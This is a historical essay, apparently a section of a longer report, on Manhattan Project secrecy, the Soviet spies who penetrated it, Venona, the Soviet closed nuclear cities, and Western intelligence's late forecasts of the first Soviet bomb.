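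If about 485,000 people worked on the project by the end of the war, 1,500 cases come to about one for every 320 people. That is fewer than one might expect, but it includes only the slips investigators noticed. Most seem to have been careless talk, and the usual penalty was a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. Some were false alarms. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

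The sabotage figure is also a count of suspected cases. Investigators never established that enemy agents had damaged anything. At K-25, someone drove nails through the covering of vital electric cables, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

A few leaks were much more revealing. In late 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, who ran conscription in the state, as saying that secret work at Clinton Engineer Works was producing a weapon that "possibly might be one to end the war". The Marshall Foundation's *Breaches of Security* (2023) reproduces his words from a list of indiscretions that the Office of Censorship compiled for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At about the same time, a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The censors had both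 stories withdrawn before they spread far. Together the stories pointed to the programme's two largest plants, but neither linked the plants or mentioned uranium.

The most detailed story appeared in the *Cleveland Press* on 13 March 1944 under the headline "Forbidden City". John Raper wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, described the armed guards and identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He had heard that mechanics each did one part of a job and passed it on unfinished, and that people nearby had heard tremendous explosions. He had only gossip about the purpose of the place. Some locals thought it was for poison gas or new explosives, and others told him about a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

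Wellerstein considers Raper's article the worst leak of the project because it described a secret laboratory, with explosions and a theoretical physicist in charge, that a spy would have had good reason to investigate. Yet the article contained none of the atomic terms on Price's list. Groves stopped *Time* magazine from following it up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

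Groves thought a radio programme had been potentially more damaging. A small station broadcast a discussion of the possibility of an atomic explosion without checking the script against the censorship rules. The information came from a scientist outside the project who had apparently picked up hints from people inside it. An enemy would have needed both the idea of a bomb, which by Groves's account was the subject of the broadcast, and the place Raper had described without knowing what it was for.

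### What Germany and Japan learned

Germany tried to find out about the project. Groves wrote in a note on a meeting of June 1944 that German agents had come to the United States through Portugal and that the authorities had caught them on arrival. The Americans then sent Germany messages in the agents' names, which Groves wrote himself. His advisers wanted to deny that any atomic work was going on, but he overruled them. He admitted to a little research, attributed it to universities and scientists outside the project, and suggested that nothing would come of it.

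Wellerstein (2013), in *Heisenberg's Dresden story*, discusses this note alongside a recollection by Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme. Heisenberg said that in about July 1944 an aide to Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, asked him whether the Americans could already have an atomic bomb. According to a message from Lisbon, the aide told him, they were threatening to drop one on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany sought peace.

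Heisenberg recalled answering that it was extremely unlikely, though not impossible. A bomb would take an enormous industrial effort, and he couldn't imagine that the Americans had already made it. His exact words are uncertain, because in his earliest account, from 1945, he simply said no, but he dismissed the warning in both versions.

Wellerstein suggests that Groves's reassuring messages may have been garbled on the way and turned into the threat. The dates and the Portuguese connection fit, but he admits the evidence is scant, and Lisbon was full of spies from both sides. Nobody has explained why the message named Dresden.

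Rumours reached Germany by other routes. In August 1944 a German physics magazine repeated a Swedish newspaper's report that the Americans were working on a uranium bomb. It claimed that five kilograms of the material would flatten buildings for 150 kilometres around, a wild exaggeration that made the story easy to ignore. The chemist Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed there was secret work abroad, because foreign scientists had stopped publishing on the subject. They did not think anyone could finish a bomb during the war.

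German scientists knew that a bomb might be possible and suspected that the Americans were working on one, but they misjudged the scale of the effort. A reliable description of Oak Ridge or Hanford would have directly addressed Heisenberg's doubt, but there is no sign that he ever received one.

American investigators found no Japanese spying on the project. The only Japanese interruption they recorded was accidental. On 10 March 1945 a balloon carrying bombs hit a power line connected to Hanford's supply, and safety devices briefly shut down all three reactors. The Americans worried less about Japanese scientists than about German ones. According to minutes quoted by Wellerstein, Groves and his colleagues met in May 1943 and favoured a Japanese naval base as the first target, partly because they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

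The absence of known spies proves little about either country, because American counterintelligence missed the Soviet agents at Los Alamos until after the war.

### Was it the best-kept secret of the war?

Wellerstein doubts that the bomb was the war's best-kept secret, though newspapers and magazines began calling it that in 1945 and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History still does. He thinks there were a great many clues for an enemy to put together, and that Groves achieved just enough secrecy to succeed with some luck.

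The record largely supports him, if we separate the existence of the sites from their purpose. People for miles around knew the sites existed. The former head of the school that once occupied Los Alamos told the Army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project there. People had been curious for several months, learned nothing more and stopped guessing. In Chicago, military intelligence officers reprimanded the editor of a student newspaper in 1945 for printing a profile of Compton. The editor later thought this absurd, because anyone could see Szilard and Enrico Fermi eating lunch in the university dining hall.

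The Army was much better at hiding what the plants were for. Wellerstein acknowledges that some outsiders guessed, but he considers a hunch very different from realising that a bomb would be ready by 1945. In his view, the most important success was that very few people at Oak Ridge or Hanford knew the other site existed, which he credits to compartmentalisation. Someone who discovered one giant plant therefore had little to connect it with the rest of the project.

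In the Army's security history, its officers claimed to have prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information", although Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) dates the history to December 1945.

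## How did Soviet spies get in, and what did they take?

In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, was reading Western journals in the university library at Voronezh when he noticed that articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. Flerov knew the field well, having discovered with a colleague in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without a neutron to set them off. He thought it unlikely that so many good researchers had lost interest at once, and concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb.

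American physicists had in fact begun withholding their fission papers in 1940 to keep the results from Germany. This protected the results, but anyone who knew the field could notice that its leading authors had stopped publishing. Otto Hahn had the same suspicion in Germany. Flerov acted on his suspicion by writing to Stalin in April 1942. Cochran and Norris, in a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, quote his plea to "build the uranium bomb without delay".

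The letter may not have changed much. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, with telling Stalin about the British and American plans in early 1942. Soviet spies in London had already told Moscow how far the secret work had got and which methods looked promising, whereas Flerov could infer from the journals only that the work existed.

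### The British sources

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that a bomb was possible and would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow that autumn, probably from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who saw some of the discussions. Another Briton spying for the Soviets, the diplomat Donald Maclean, sent word of the bomb at about the same time, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history written for the US Department of Energy.

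Maclean and Cairncross both belonged to the group of Soviet agents later called the Cambridge Five. They had entered government service through the usual routes for Cambridge graduates, and Britain did not start systematically checking officials' backgrounds until the early 1950s. Maclean was a British liaison with the American Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and 1948. He fled to the Soviet Union in 1951, and the investigation that followed led to Cairncross. In 1993, Cairncross still denied that he had passed the atomic information.

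The Soviet government did nothing with the MAUD report for almost a year. Holloway gives two reasons in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that was years away could not help stop it. Beria also suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge agents seemed too good.

Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work arrived. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of it, read the MAUD report that autumn and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Two of those colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had calculated in 1941 that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, but the German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish.

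### Four spies at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence code-named the Western bomb project ENORMOZ, and Moscow pressed its officers in the United States to find sources inside it. American investigators stopped several of these attempts. In February 1943 they learned that Soviet agents had approached physicists at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and, where they could, had them drafted and posted to other work. In early 1944 the Chicago laboratory dismissed several employees whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets.

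Most of the spies who succeeded had volunteered, so investigators had no clumsy recruitment attempt to discover. OSTI attributes most cases to ideological sympathy and few to money. That sympathy gave the Soviet Union an advantage over Germany, because the American Communist Party had thousands of members, many of them highly educated.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and Communist, joined the British atomic project and volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1941. The British cleared him for secret work despite a report of his Communist past, and Groves relied on their vetting when Britain sent him and other scientists to join the Manhattan Project. Fuchs moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in 1944. By June 1945 he had given his Soviet contacts a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. After the war he returned to Britain, worked on its weapons programme and kept spying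 until 1949. He confessed in January 1950.

Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard physics student when the project hired him, so a background check had little to examine. He contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. His reports on implosion were less detailed than Fuchs's, but they were independent, so officials in Moscow who worried about planted information could check one account against the other. The FBI identified him in the early 1950s, but he refused to admit anything. The government let the matter drop because a trial would have revealed how it had found him.

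David Greenglass was an Army machinist and, as he later described himself, "a good Communist". The Army nevertheless assigned him to Oak Ridge for a few weeks and then to Los Alamos, where he worked on the explosive charges for the implosion bomb. He passed descriptions of them through his wife, Ruth, to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers for Soviet intelligence. Fuchs's confession in 1950 led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who confessed and implicated Rosenberg.

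The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, was not publicly known until 2019, when the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him. He was an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering, and he worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously. The FBI learned about him from an informant inside the Communist Party, but by then he had left the United States. He settled in the Soviet Union.

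After Seborer's exposure, the *New York Times* suggested that he had probably known more than the other three. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, rejects this in *Oscar Seborer*. He notes that the laboratory's compartmentalisation rules covered technicians, and he finds no record of what Seborer passed. He judges Seborer's access, like Greenglass's, to have been interesting but narrow. Fuchs could attend technical meetings across the whole laboratory and understood the physics of implosion better than almost anyone. Compartmentalisation limited what a disloyal machinist could take but offered little protection against a senior theorist whose job required him to see how the parts fitted together.

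### What the spies knew about the plants

Fuchs also knew about the production side of the programme, which was unusual for a senior scientist. Before he went to Los Alamos, he consulted for Kellex, the company that designed the K-25 diffusion plant. By his own account, he developed the theory of the plant's control system, and he suggested ways to make the plant more efficient.

OSTI lists two other sources, code-named QUANTUM and MAR, among the agents whom nobody has positively identified. QUANTUM handed over material on gaseous diffusion in the summer of 1943, and then he disappeared from the record. MAR, a physicist, was already supplying information when he moved to Hanford that October. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and walked out. Soviet officers wanted to recruit him but never discovered who he was.

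Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on a reactor project in Canada and, like Fuchs, came with British clearance. He visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and once met Groves. In February 1945 he told Soviet intelligence what he had learned. That September, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed May. British police arrested May in March 1946, and he was the first of the scientists to be caught. Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist on the Canadian project, also spied for the Soviet Union and defected there in 1950.

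George Koval probably saw more of Oak Ridge than any other known Soviet agent. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him in 1943, gave him technical training and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944, evidently without discovering that he had lived in the Soviet Union.

Koval's job was to measure radiation and protect workers from it, which took him into parts of the site that most employees never entered. He could learn on these rounds which buildings handled radioactive material, what the material was, and how the operations were connected. He would have learned much less from them about how to make a diffusion barrier. In 1945 he moved to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, which prepared polonium for the device that supplied a bomb's first neutrons.

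Koval left the United States in 1948, before the FBI began to investigate him. His work became widely known only in November 2007, when President Vladimir Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation. Russian officials credited him with speeding up the Soviet bomb, but few of his reports are public, so their praise is weak evidence of how much he contributed.

### How Venona exposed them

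The Army's security officers claimed that no substantial amount of information had escaped during the war. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that this claim appears on a page of the official history that the Department of Energy withheld by mistake until September 2014. He dates the history to 1944, while Batvinis dates it to December 1945. If Batvinis is right, the claim was out of date when the officers made it, because Gouzenko had exposed May three months earlier.

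The officers judged their success by the cases they had detected. They did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). The evidence against Fuchs and Hall came from Venona, a secret project that US Army codebreakers had begun in 1943 to read Soviet intelligence telegrams.

A Soviet cipher clerk used a codebook to turn a message into groups of digits, then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad. Only the sender and the recipient were supposed to have copies of the pad. If nobody used a page twice, an outsider could not recover the message. But in 1942 the Soviet makers of the pads printed thousands of duplicate pages, and clerks used some of the same digits for different telegrams.

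That mistake let the codebreakers remove the random digits. If two coded messages, P1 and P2, share the same pad digits, K, the transmitted versions are C1 = P1 + K and C2 = P2 + K. Subtracting one from the other cancels K, leaving C1 − C2 = P1 − P2. Analysts could then test common words and phrases against the difference, although they still had to reconstruct the codebook.

In December 1946 the codebreakers read part of a wartime telegram that listed scientists on the Manhattan Project, and by 1949 they had enough to point investigators to Fuchs. Other decrypts confirmed the roles of Greenglass and the Rosenbergs. The American government kept the codebreakers' work secret until it released the decrypts in 1995.

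Venona proved that the official history was wrong, but it is an incomplete record of the spying. The codebreakers never read most of the telegrams, and they found nothing about Seborer's group. Klehr and Haynes identified him from FBI files and from notes the journalist Alexander Vassiliev took in Soviet intelligence archives.

### How much time did espionage save?

Historians agree that the spies helped the Soviet Union, but they disagree about how much. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that it saved "months or even years". Glazzard (2019) argues in *Klaus Fuchs* that the Soviet Union was able to test a bomb in 1949 largely because of Fuchs.

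Testimony from the Soviet participants suggests that the spying helped their programme substantially. Kurchatov told a senior official that the intelligence had supplied "very important guidelines for our research". Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design laboratory, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs. Khariton also told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

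Holloway gives more weight to the physicists who received the material. He thinks they could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly. They had begun studying chain reactions before the war, and they had to check Fuchs's description because it might have been unreliable. They also learned a great deal from public sources. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and the Smyth Report, published the same month, described the main routes to fissile material.

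In 1946 one group of American experts predicted that the Soviet Union would need about five years to build an atomic bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The first Soviet test came about two years sooner than they predicted. Espionage could explain the difference, but the experts may also have underestimated Soviet industry.

The mistakes the spies prevented are a better measure of the time they saved. The clearest example is the plutonium gun, which Los Alamos abandoned in 1944 because of the metal's stray neutrons. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, and Holloway says the problem was completely new to them when Fuchs reported it. Without his warning, they might have designed a gun and discovered the fault only when their reactors began to produce samples. Los Alamos needed about a year to make implosion work after it gave up the gun, so a similar Soviet delay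 would fit the estimate of 12 to 18 months. The delay might have been shorter, because a small experimental reactor that started in Moscow in December 1946 could have supplied traces of plutonium well before there was enough for a bomb.

Stolen information could also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb, which turned out not to work. Soviet officials gave the material to Zeldovich's group but withheld it from a second group that included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

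### What the spies could not supply

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product, but no atomic spy could carry away enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. The Soviet Union had to make its own, and it put little effort into this for most of the war. Kurchatov's laboratory had 50 scientists at the end of 1943 and about 100 a year later, according to Cochran and Norris. In September 1944, after reading stolen reports for almost two years, Kurchatov wrote to Beria about the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad and complained that the situation at home was "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, published by the Wilson Center).

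Even in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people. Stalin ordered a crash programme that August, two weeks after Hiroshima. His officials did not yet know where to find enough uranium. They knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a Czechoslovak mine that was too small.

Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the experimental reactor. That may be about as much time as some historians think all the spies saved, although saving a year on the reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb a year closer. Large deposits in eastern Germany later supplied much of the programme's ore. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

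Enrichment is a good test of how far stolen knowledge could replace industrial experience. Fuchs had worked on the theory of K-25, and QUANTUM had supplied material on the same process. Even so, the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, six years after the Americans used theirs at Hiroshima. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun-type design if this uranium had been available sooner.

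Plutonium production also ran into trouble, and the engineers had to shut down their first production reactor for lengthy repairs. Kurchatov had originally promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947. He had a detailed description of the American design from June 1945, but the first Soviet test came only on 29 August 1949. The crash programme had taken four years, compared with just under three from the formal start of the Manhattan Project to its first test. The war had devastated much of the Soviet Union, so the comparison is not a fair measure of its engineers' ability. But if the design had been the main obstacle, having it should have made the Soviet programme much faster than the American one.

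## What did the West know of the Soviet programme before its first test?

The Soviet Union had to build its own plants to produce fissile material, and Stalin gave the job to his secret police. Lavrenty Beria, who took charge of the crash programme in August 1945, could use prisoners from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps, as builders. His organisation also guarded the plants, censored their workers' mail and put its own generals in many senior posts.

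### Towns that were not on the map

Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* lists ten closed cities, fenced towns that each housed a nuclear plant or laboratory and its workers. By the end of 1947 builders were working on four of them: Sarov, where Khariton's laboratory designed the bomb; Ozersk, which made plutonium; and Novouralsk and Lesnoy, which were to enrich uranium. Seversk followed in 1949 and the other five in the 1950s.

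The planners chose sites for the cities in dense forest deep inland, where spies and bombers could not easily reach them. Mapmakers left the cities off maps. In ordinary documents, each city went by the name of another town and a number, like a post-office box, so Sarov was Arzamas-16 and Ozersk was Chelyabinsk-40.

Sarov's restricted area covered 232 square kilometres, almost as much as the Oak Ridge reservation, and had 1,400 guards in 1947. Residents of the zone outside its double fence needed permits, and outsiders could not stay there overnight or pick mushrooms. The government banned flights over its critical nuclear plants.

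The plutonium site at Ozersk covered some 90 square kilometres, about one-twentieth the size of Hanford, according to Cochran and Norris in *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex*. Its first reactor was designed for 100 megawatts of heat, compared with 250 for each reactor at Hanford. Builders finished the reactor in 18 months, and it started on 19 June 1948.

Inside the plants, officials used code names for materials and changed them from time to time. Natural uranium was called lead, tar, bismuth, phosphorus, titanium or A-9, and each plant had its own names. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, recalled sending a box of plutonium paste to the next plant without knowing how much paste it held. Even after he became chief engineer, only the director knew the production plan. Clerks made a single copy of each document.

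### Kurchatov's letter about the steam

The need for concealment also determined where the plutonium plant was built. The first proposal was a remote site near the Ufa River, but on 14 November 1945 Kurchatov wrote to Beria asking him to build the plant at Lake Kyzyltash in the southern Urals instead.

Kurchatov's main concern was steam from the cooling towers that the plant would have needed at the original site. He explained that the water in the towers would be at about 80 degrees Celsius and would give off large quantities of steam, especially in winter, which would "compromise the concealment" of the plant. A lake held enough water to cool the reactor without towers.

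The main objection to the new site was that a reconnaissance pilot could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov found this unconvincing because that part of the Urals has many lakes of similar shape close together. The government moved the plant, and Ozersk grew up beside it.

Kurchatov guarded against aerial reconnaissance long before it reached the site. By Bukharin's account, the first aircraft to cross the plutonium plant was the American U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in May 1960. Using the lake eliminated the steam, but the reactors discharged hot water into it, and Cochran and Norris report that an American Landsat satellite later photographed the plume.

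### Prisoners, soldiers and residents

According to Bukharin, more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk in late 1947 and about 10,000 at Sarov. There were over 18,000 at Novouralsk in 1950–51 and over 27,000 in 1953 at Zheleznogorsk, where they were building an underground plutonium plant. At least 15 of the Gulag's 114 camps supported nuclear construction. In 1950 those 15 held about 100,000 people, less than 4 per cent of all Gulag prisoners.

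Cochran and Norris repeat a much higher figure for Ozersk alone, of 70,000 inmates from 12 camps. If all of them had been there at once, Ozersk would have had 70 per cent as many prisoners as all 15 nuclear camps had in 1950. The figure may count everyone who passed through Ozersk over several years, or it may include other sites. Bukharin's number is the better guide to how many prisoners worked there at one time.

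Prisoners were only part of the workforce, and soldiers also made up a large share of the builders. If the 1951 total of more than 600,000 people includes prisoners, the 100,000 in the camps were about a sixth of it. Excluding uranium miners and prospectors, the total was roughly 300,000, more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak. But by 1951 the Soviet Union was building up an arsenal, so the comparison is between programmes at different stages.

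Construction workers were a serious risk to secrecy. Many at Hanford had quit and gone home knowing where the plant was. The Soviet secret police tried to prevent this. They did not send prisoners to nuclear sites if their sentences were shorter than five years or had less than three years left. When the work was finished, the prisoners served out their terms in the remote northern camps at Vorkuta. After their release, the authorities sent them to the far north or Central Asia, and allowed some back into central Russia only in 1955. According to one Russian journalist, other prisoners came to regard a nuclear assignment as "effectively the same as a death sentence".

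Soldiers signed a non-disclosure agreement that bound them for 25 years after their service. The secret police also had orders to hire them as civilians for other special projects, which kept them under supervision.

Scientists and engineers in the closed cities had to promise not to name any nearby town, river or lake. They could not telephone anyone outside, and at first they could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. When the rules loosened in the mid-1950s, managers still paid a bonus of half a month's salary to anyone who spent a holiday in the city. As in the Manhattan Project, many people believed in the work, but Soviet workers also had good reason to fear arrest.

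### What Germans reported

Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The most productive sources were Germans. After the war the Soviet Union had recruited or deported well over a hundred German specialists for atomic work, and they still had colleagues and families at home.

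Henry Lowenhaupt was one of the scientists who tracked the Germans working in the Soviet Union, first for the Manhattan Project's intelligence section and then for the CIA. He recalls in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the Germans' intercepted letters yielded far more than attempts to place agents in East German institutes. Soviet censors removed most of the technical content and gave all the writers the same Moscow post box as a return address. But in October 1946 Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for Germany's wartime programme, sent a letter postmarked Elektrostal, a steel town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow.

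Early in 1947 Adolf Krebs, a German physicist, confirmed that Riehl's group in the Soviet Union was producing uranium metal on a large scale. He had learned this when Soviet officials flew him to Moscow, without his consent, for a job interview. They let him go home to East Germany, and he fled to the West. He was one of four scientists who defected after such interviews. The Soviet authorities then tightened their rules and told East Germans nothing more about their colleagues in Russia.

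From 1948, returning prisoners of war described laboratories they had helped to build on the Black Sea coast. The leading German scientists could have told the West much more, but Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, explains that most of them got home only in 1954 and 1955, years after the first test. By then they had spent several years in routine jobs and their knowledge was out of date. Soviet managers had also kept them away from weapons work, so even an early defector probably could not have said when a bomb would be ready.

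Some of the best work with the letters also came too late. In 1951, two years after the first test, British analysts tried to locate a group of German biophysicists who were allowed to write about little except the weather. The analysts compared about a dozen of the group's weather descriptions with Soviet weather charts, and only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. One letter described a journey from Moscow by train and bus. The analysts checked its times against railway timetables and placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, the town nearest the plutonium plant.

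### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The West's best early clue came from a supplier to the Soviet programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told American officers in Berlin that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took the calcium to Berlin in boxes addressed to a town in Ukraine. The engineer thought it was used to slow something down in an atomic process.

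According to Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, he was right about the connection, although he had the purpose wrong. Calcium combines readily with oxygen and fluorine, so heating it with uranium oxide or fluoride removes those elements and leaves uranium metal, the fuel for reactors like Hanford's. Riehl's company had made its wartime uranium this way.

By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons a month, twice the rate the engineer had given. The Soviets also wanted the calcium distilled to make it very pure. American analysts checked whether any ordinary industry could use so much:

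- In wartime Germany, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio valves, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings.
- American manufacturers made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic uses.
- A British survey of other uses, in Britain and on the Continent, was meant to rule out a false trail.

The required purity was further evidence. Traces of some elements, above all boron, absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. The Soviet specification eventually allowed less than one part per million of boron. An American laboratory analysed samples from Bitterfeld in late 1947 and found them pure enough for reactor fuel.

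An agent with access to the factory's records then reported that three railway wagons of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, where Riehl worked. British intelligence already knew that a ten-ton wagon of Czechoslovak uranium ore was going to the same town every ten days. Together, the shipments showed that Elektrostal had a uranium factory and not just a laboratory.

The quantity of calcium also indicated the size of the programme. Thirty tons a month could make about 60 tons of uranium metal, or 720 tons a year. Analysts later estimated that two reactors of Hanford's size would need about 500 tons a year plus 200 tons for their first loading, a total of about 700 tons. In June 1947 they concluded that the Soviets appeared to be building two such reactors.

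The Manhattan Project had spread its orders among several firms to prevent anyone from inferring their purpose, but the Soviet programme placed a huge order with one factory, at Bitterfeld in occupied Germany, for calcium purer than any ordinary customer would need. By 1948 a British agent there was supplying monthly figures for each box shipped. Lowenhaupt thought the British and Americans then knew as much about the calcium operation as the Russians did. They still had almost no information about what happened to the calcium after it crossed the Soviet border.

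The West could also use the factory to interfere with the Soviet programme. American officials blocked deliveries of the vacuum pumps and special steel that Bitterfeld needed, though Lowenhaupt was unsure whether this slowed the Soviets at all. In 1948 British and American officers planned to poison the calcium with boron-10, the boron isotope that absorbs neutrons most strongly. A small enough dose might pass a chemical test and still ruin the uranium. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year, the agent decided he would be caught, and the first Soviet test made the plan pointless.

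### Five forecasts

American intelligence made the following forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. They appear in Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but before 1953 "doubtful" |
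| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these. The test came about ten months before the CIA's earliest possible date and almost four years before its most likely one. Historians describe the size of the error differently. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three years, while History News Network puts it at one to four years.

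Other Western forecasts were also too late. The British Joint Intelligence Committee expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. According to Asterisk, the physicist Arthur Compton told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952, and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970.

A few weeks after the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said "I don't think we were taken by surprise", as Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. This is hard to accept, because the test came before even the earliest date his agency had thought possible for a Soviet bomb.

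### Why they were years out

The analysts' most important mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. Britain and the United States had bought up most of the high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They concluded that this was too little for two large reactors, and discounted the evidence from Bitterfeld.

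The Soviets really were short of uranium, and Kurchatov had to load his first production reactor with all that was available in the country. But they were willing to mine ore with as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, and by 1946 they were working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. By mid-1949 they had enough distilled calcium to make about 1,360 tons of uranium metal, by the same two-to-one ratio. The American ore estimate gave 850 tons as the probable figure and 1,320 as the maximum.

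A shortage of ore was a poor reason to expect a late first bomb, because the 514 tons of oxide was already more than enough for the first loading of two Hanford-size reactors. Scarce uranium would limit the number of bombs the Soviets could make much more than it would delay the first one. In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves but did not change its expected date for the first bomb. Its memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), put the Soviet stockpile in 1955 at no more than 20 bombs.

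The analysts also misjudged when the Soviet programme had reached its first milestone. They admitted in the same memorandum that their projections had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at most a very small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi had started in December 1942, and that in the worst case the Soviets would now advance at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from Fermi's reactor to their first test. Thirty-one months from June 1947 is January 1950, which is presumably how the analysts reached their earliest date.

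But Kurchatov's experimental reactor had been running since 25 December 1946, as Cochran and Norris record. Thirty-one months from then is late July 1949, about a month before the actual test. On these dates the American timeline fitted the Soviet programme very well, although Steury argues that it was not a valid guide. The fit was partly luck, since a stolen design helped the Soviets while rebuilding their country slowed them. The analysts counted from a date five months too late and then treated the American pace as the worst case when it should have been their main forecast.

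Lowenhaupt and his colleagues had a clue to when the reactor actually started. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity limits based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that the new limits were based on results from the working reactor. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed them to tests on a much smaller assembly and thought the reactor had started in mid- to late 1947.

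Until at least 1950, CIA analysts also believed that espionage against the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets. They therefore had no reason to expect the Soviets to avoid any of the mistakes that had delayed the Americans.

A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He blamed the reliance on prewar geology, while Lowenhaupt blamed pride. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from agents. He also notes that none of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

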